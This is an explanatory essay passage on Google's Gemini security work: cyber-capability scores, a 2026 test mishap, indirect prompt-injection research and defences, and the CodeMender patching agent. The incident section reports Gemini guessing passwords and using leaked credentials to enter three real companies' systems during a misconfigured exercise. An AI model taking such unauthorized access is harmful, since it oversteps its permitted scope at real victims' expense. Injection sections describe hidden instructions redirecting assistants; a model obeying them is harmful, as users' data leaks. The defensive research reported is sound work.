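The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Gemini 4 Argon was released in October 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a further assessment against the critical level and independent testing.

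Gemini 4 Carbon came out two weeks after Argon. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). The benchmark measures how well a model finds weak points in complex software, and Carbon easily beat the previous record, according to *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Carbon's score isn't comparable with the 6.25% from 2025 because the tests are different.

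Google gave Carbon first to vetted defenders, through its Fairwind Program. This suggests that Google worried about what others might do with the model, but it doesn't establish that Carbon had reached the critical level. The policy fits Flynn's view that AI is both a threat and a benefit to cybersecurity, which he expressed in an interview with SecurityWeek. He expected familiar threats such as extortion and attacks by governments to continue, with AI making attackers more capable, but he also called AI a big part of the solution, including to problems that predate it. He did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Early access helps defenders most if they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model.

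### The Gemini test incident

Gemini has also accidentally broken into real companies' systems. In May 2026 the testing firm Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one real system. In two other cases it found credentials in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, Irregular is the new name of Pattern Labs, which supplied the 50 challenges in Flynn's paper.

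Irregular said the same problem lay behind incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats the incident as more about managing a supplier than about what the models can do. Constantin has a point about the cause, since Gemini was attacking what it had been told to treat as an exercise. But the incident is still some evidence about capability, because the break-ins worked on systems that weren't built as targets. Since the methods were basic, it is stronger evidence that some companies' defences are weak.

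Google says that Gemini did no damage and stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real. By then, however, it had already got in. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026), which makes its account hard for outsiders to check.

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google notified the affected companies but confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Flynn conceded in 2018 that Uber should have disclosed its breach earlier, but that breach exposed millions of people's data, so his concession doesn't imply that he thinks Google should have disclosed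 these incidents sooner. These reports contain no comment from him.

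## Defending Gemini and repairing software

### How hidden instructions work

Gemini is itself a target, particularly now that it can read people's email and act for them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them, a newsletter from a stranger, contains a line telling AI assistants to report that the office is closed on Friday. If the attack works, the summary tells the user that the office is closed on Friday instead of just mentioning the newsletter.

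This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the newsletter as one run of text, and only its training helps it tell which parts are instructions to follow. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on websites, by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable separation built in.

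A false notice about Friday is only a nuisance. But an assistant that can also open files and send mail could leak private data in the same way, and the user might see only an ordinary summary.

### What the Gemini paper tested

In May 2025 Flynn and 13 colleagues published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). His name is listed last, a position often given to a project's senior member, so it is weak evidence of how much of the research he did.

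The attacker in the paper can plant text in material that Gemini retrieves, such as an email, and wants Gemini to mishandle the user's data or permissions. To play this attacker, DeepMind built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, because searching for weaknesses by hand was too slow for models that change so quickly. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a plainer account of the work, lists six defences that the team tested:

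- in-context learning, which adds examples to the prompt to show the model how to respond to an attack
- spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it from the user's request
- paraphrasing, which rewords the retrieved text to break up a carefully worded attack
- classifiers, separate models that look for signs of an attack
- self-reflection, in which the model checks its own work for manipulation
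- perplexity filters, which flag text that is statistically unusual

Such defences significantly reduced the success of basic attacks. But spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective when the automated attacker could adapt to them. Google DeepMind concluded that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

This is the right standard, because a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may fail when someone rewords one. Real attackers rarely see how a stranger's assistant responded to their email, so they get less feedback than DeepMind's system did, but they can practise on their own Gemini accounts and send victims only the version that worked.

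Later in 2025, Milad Nasr and others, including six more of Flynn's co-authors, used adaptive attacks on twelve popular defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini to resist prompt injections, a process it calls model hardening. The automated attacker generated injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios. The team trained Gemini on these examples to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. Google DeepMind wrote that this lowered the success rate of attacks without significantly affecting normal tasks, and called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date.

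It also said that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. The aim was to make attacks harder and costlier. Flynn's paper on cyberattacks applied the same economic reasoning to attackers who use AI.

### Gemini in later tests

Gemini 2.5 may have been Google's most secure model family, but it compared badly with other companies' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action without revealing it in the reply to the user.

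Every model failed at least sometimes. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about eight attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly 140 against Claude Opus 4.5.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google because Gemini 2.5 Pro was several months older than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios, and Google did not, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The attack success rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for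 attacks of this kind.

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition worked against recent Gemini models. That is a large improvement, but people had written those attacks against older models, so the test is close to the static kind that Flynn and his co-authors had warned about.

Kurakin and colleagues, a DeepMind team that includes four of Flynn's co-authors but not Flynn, ran an adaptive test with 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker tries to make the model do something harmless but irrelevant, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked for a tutoring session. The attacker was an automated system running on Gemini 4 Argon, and it had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

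| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

Each version did better than the one before, and Argon did far better than the rest. It also far outperformed three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which each resisted in only 1% of scenarios. But Argon still gave way in about a third of the scenarios. The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show whether Google has caught up with them.

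The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. Testing with only that model could have made the problem look solved. If the pattern holds, each improvement in AI models will help attackers as well as defenders, and a good score will be out of date when a stronger model appears.

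Gemini may do better in real use than in these tests, for two reasons. The team switched off the defences that Google puts around the model, and the tests used harmless actions, whereas the model might refuse harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions partly to separate resistance to injections from general caution. They also argued, reasonably, that an attacker could chain several innocent steps into something harmful, though they tested only single steps.

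### The layers around the model

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the outer defences as of April 2026. Workspace is Google's set of office applications, including Gmail and Docs.

Suppose the newsletter had told the assistant to email a private file to a stranger. Google trains Gemini to ignore such an instruction, and separate machine learning systems and specially prompted language models add further checks. If these all fail, fixed rules may still stop the attack, because they apply even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. Some rules require the user to confirm certain actions, some clean up web addresses, and some limit which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Confirmation depends on the user reading the question, however, and people who see too many such questions tend to click yes.

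Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated systems, outside researchers in its bug bounty programme, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and record it in a central catalogue, then generate variants to retrain the defences. They can change the fixed rules fastest because that needs only a new configuration. Finally, they simulate attacks on applications such as Gmail with and without a defence to measure its effect.

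The procedure is sensible, but Gavish doesn't publish the success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the layers work together. Gavish doesn't claim a complete fix either, and calls the attack "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Some outside evidence suggests that gaps remained in Gemini's defenses. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed that hidden instructions in a WhatsApp message could lead Gemini to leak a user's data after reading the notification. The researchers had earlier used Google Calendar invitations in a similar way.

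Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with outer defences on, using Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google supplies it to developers. Their attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts at each. This result isn't comparable with the 1% in the table, because the scenarios, attacker and number of attempts were different, and the developers' version may not have the same layers of defence as Workspace.

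Another way to limit the damage is to give an assistant less access. Flynn argued in June 2026 that an AI agent's permissions should change with its task, according to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026).

### CodeMender: from crash to patch

AI has worsened the shortage of bug fixers that Katie Moussouris warned about in 2018. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, has found zero-days even in well-tested software. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) argued that people alone would struggle to keep up with such discoveries. CodeMender is an AI agent that uses Gemini Deep Think models to write the fixes. The announcement credits 13 other people for the work, so Flynn's byline doesn't mean he invented CodeMender.

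One of their examples starts with a crash report showing a heap buffer overflow, meaning the program had accessed memory past the end of a block set aside for it. Attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to run their own code. The underlying mistake was somewhere other than the point of the crash, so the obvious repair, adding a check there, would not have corrected it.

The program was reading XML, a format in which labelled elements can contain other elements. A program can keep track of them with a stack, adding an element when it opens and removing it when it closes. This program managed its stack incorrectly, which caused the overflow. CodeMender traced the crash back to that mistake using a code search tool and a debugger, which is a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Its patch changed only a few lines. Adding a check at the point of the crash might have left the faulty stack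 to cause errors elsewhere.

CodeMender then tests its patch automatically. It can examine the code without running it, watch it run, compare the behaviour of the old and new versions, or fuzz it by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. It can also use solvers, programs that work out whether a logical condition could ever be true. A separate tool based on a language model compares the original and changed code to find anything the patch might have broken. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch and tries again.

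Only patches that pass go to a human reviewer, and in October 2025 people reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project. Human review is important because tests catch only the problems they cover, and a language model that judges a patch may miss the same mistakes as the one that wrote it.

### Preventing a whole class of flaws

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone finds a flaw in it. Popa and Flynn give the example of libwebp, a widely used image compression library that Google develops. In 2023 an attacker exploited a buffer overflow in libwebp as part of an attack on iPhones that required no click from the victim.

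CodeMender annotated parts of the library to specify how much memory each piece of code may use. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, uses these annotations to insert checks that stop the program before it goes outside its permitted memory. When an annotation caused an error or a failed test, CodeMender corrected its own work.

Popa and Flynn overstated the benefit when they wrote that the annotations would have made the 2023 flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever". An attacker might still be able to crash the program, and the checks protect only people whose copy was built with a compiler that supports them. But preventing a type of flaw is more valuable than repairing one instance, because it also covers mistakes that nobody has found yet.

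### Results and the burden on maintainers

In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes for open source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. It is unclear how many the projects accepted. Popa and Flynn wrote that they had "upstreamed" all 72, which usually means that the original projects had adopted them. But they also wrote that they had begun submitting patches to important libraries and that "many" had been accepted. They didn't say how many were accepted or rejected, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

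A patch also creates work for open source maintainers, often volunteers, who must read it, understand it and take responsibility for it afterwards. In *From Finding to Fixing*, a Google post from July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledged that AI submissions were overwhelming maintainers. Many had received large volumes of AI-written patches that took more time to sort and review than they were worth, and many developers had published rules on AI contributions to limit the burden.

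Kilian and Ingram announced a beta service that joins CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open source software. OSS-Fuzz has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, so 72 fixes in six months is small by comparison. OSS-Fuzz now passes details of a crash to CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. The beta covers only memory safety flaws in C or C++ projects.

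Google's answer to the maintainers is that it checks each project's rules and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. It tests each patch in an isolated environment to confirm that the code compiles, the crash is gone and the project's functionality tests still pass. Google engineers then review the patch. Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches automatically but can opt out at any time.

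This addresses the worst complaints, since a patch for a confirmed crash is much more useful than a speculative report. Starting from a real crash also avoids most false alarms. But Kilian and Ingram called the review by Google engineers temporary. If Google ends it, maintainers will again be the first to read the patches, and the service will save them time only if the automatic checks are good enough.

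### The commercial version

Google now also offers CodeMender to businesses, and Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes a broader product than the one Popa and Flynn announced. It searches for vulnerabilities as well as fixing them, and supports languages including Java, Python, Go and Rust. To confirm a flaw is real, it builds a working attack and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer controls. It then writes a patch, but a developer must approve every change.

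Google has restricted access to the version that uses Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, as it has with Gemini 4 Carbon. Only a small set of governments and trusted partners can use it, though Google plans to widen access.

Google Cloud claims that CodeMender fixes vulnerabilities better than AI models do alone, but gives no figures. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn said they intended to publish technical papers in the coming months. Neither the product page nor the July 2026 post cites such a paper or updates the count of 72.
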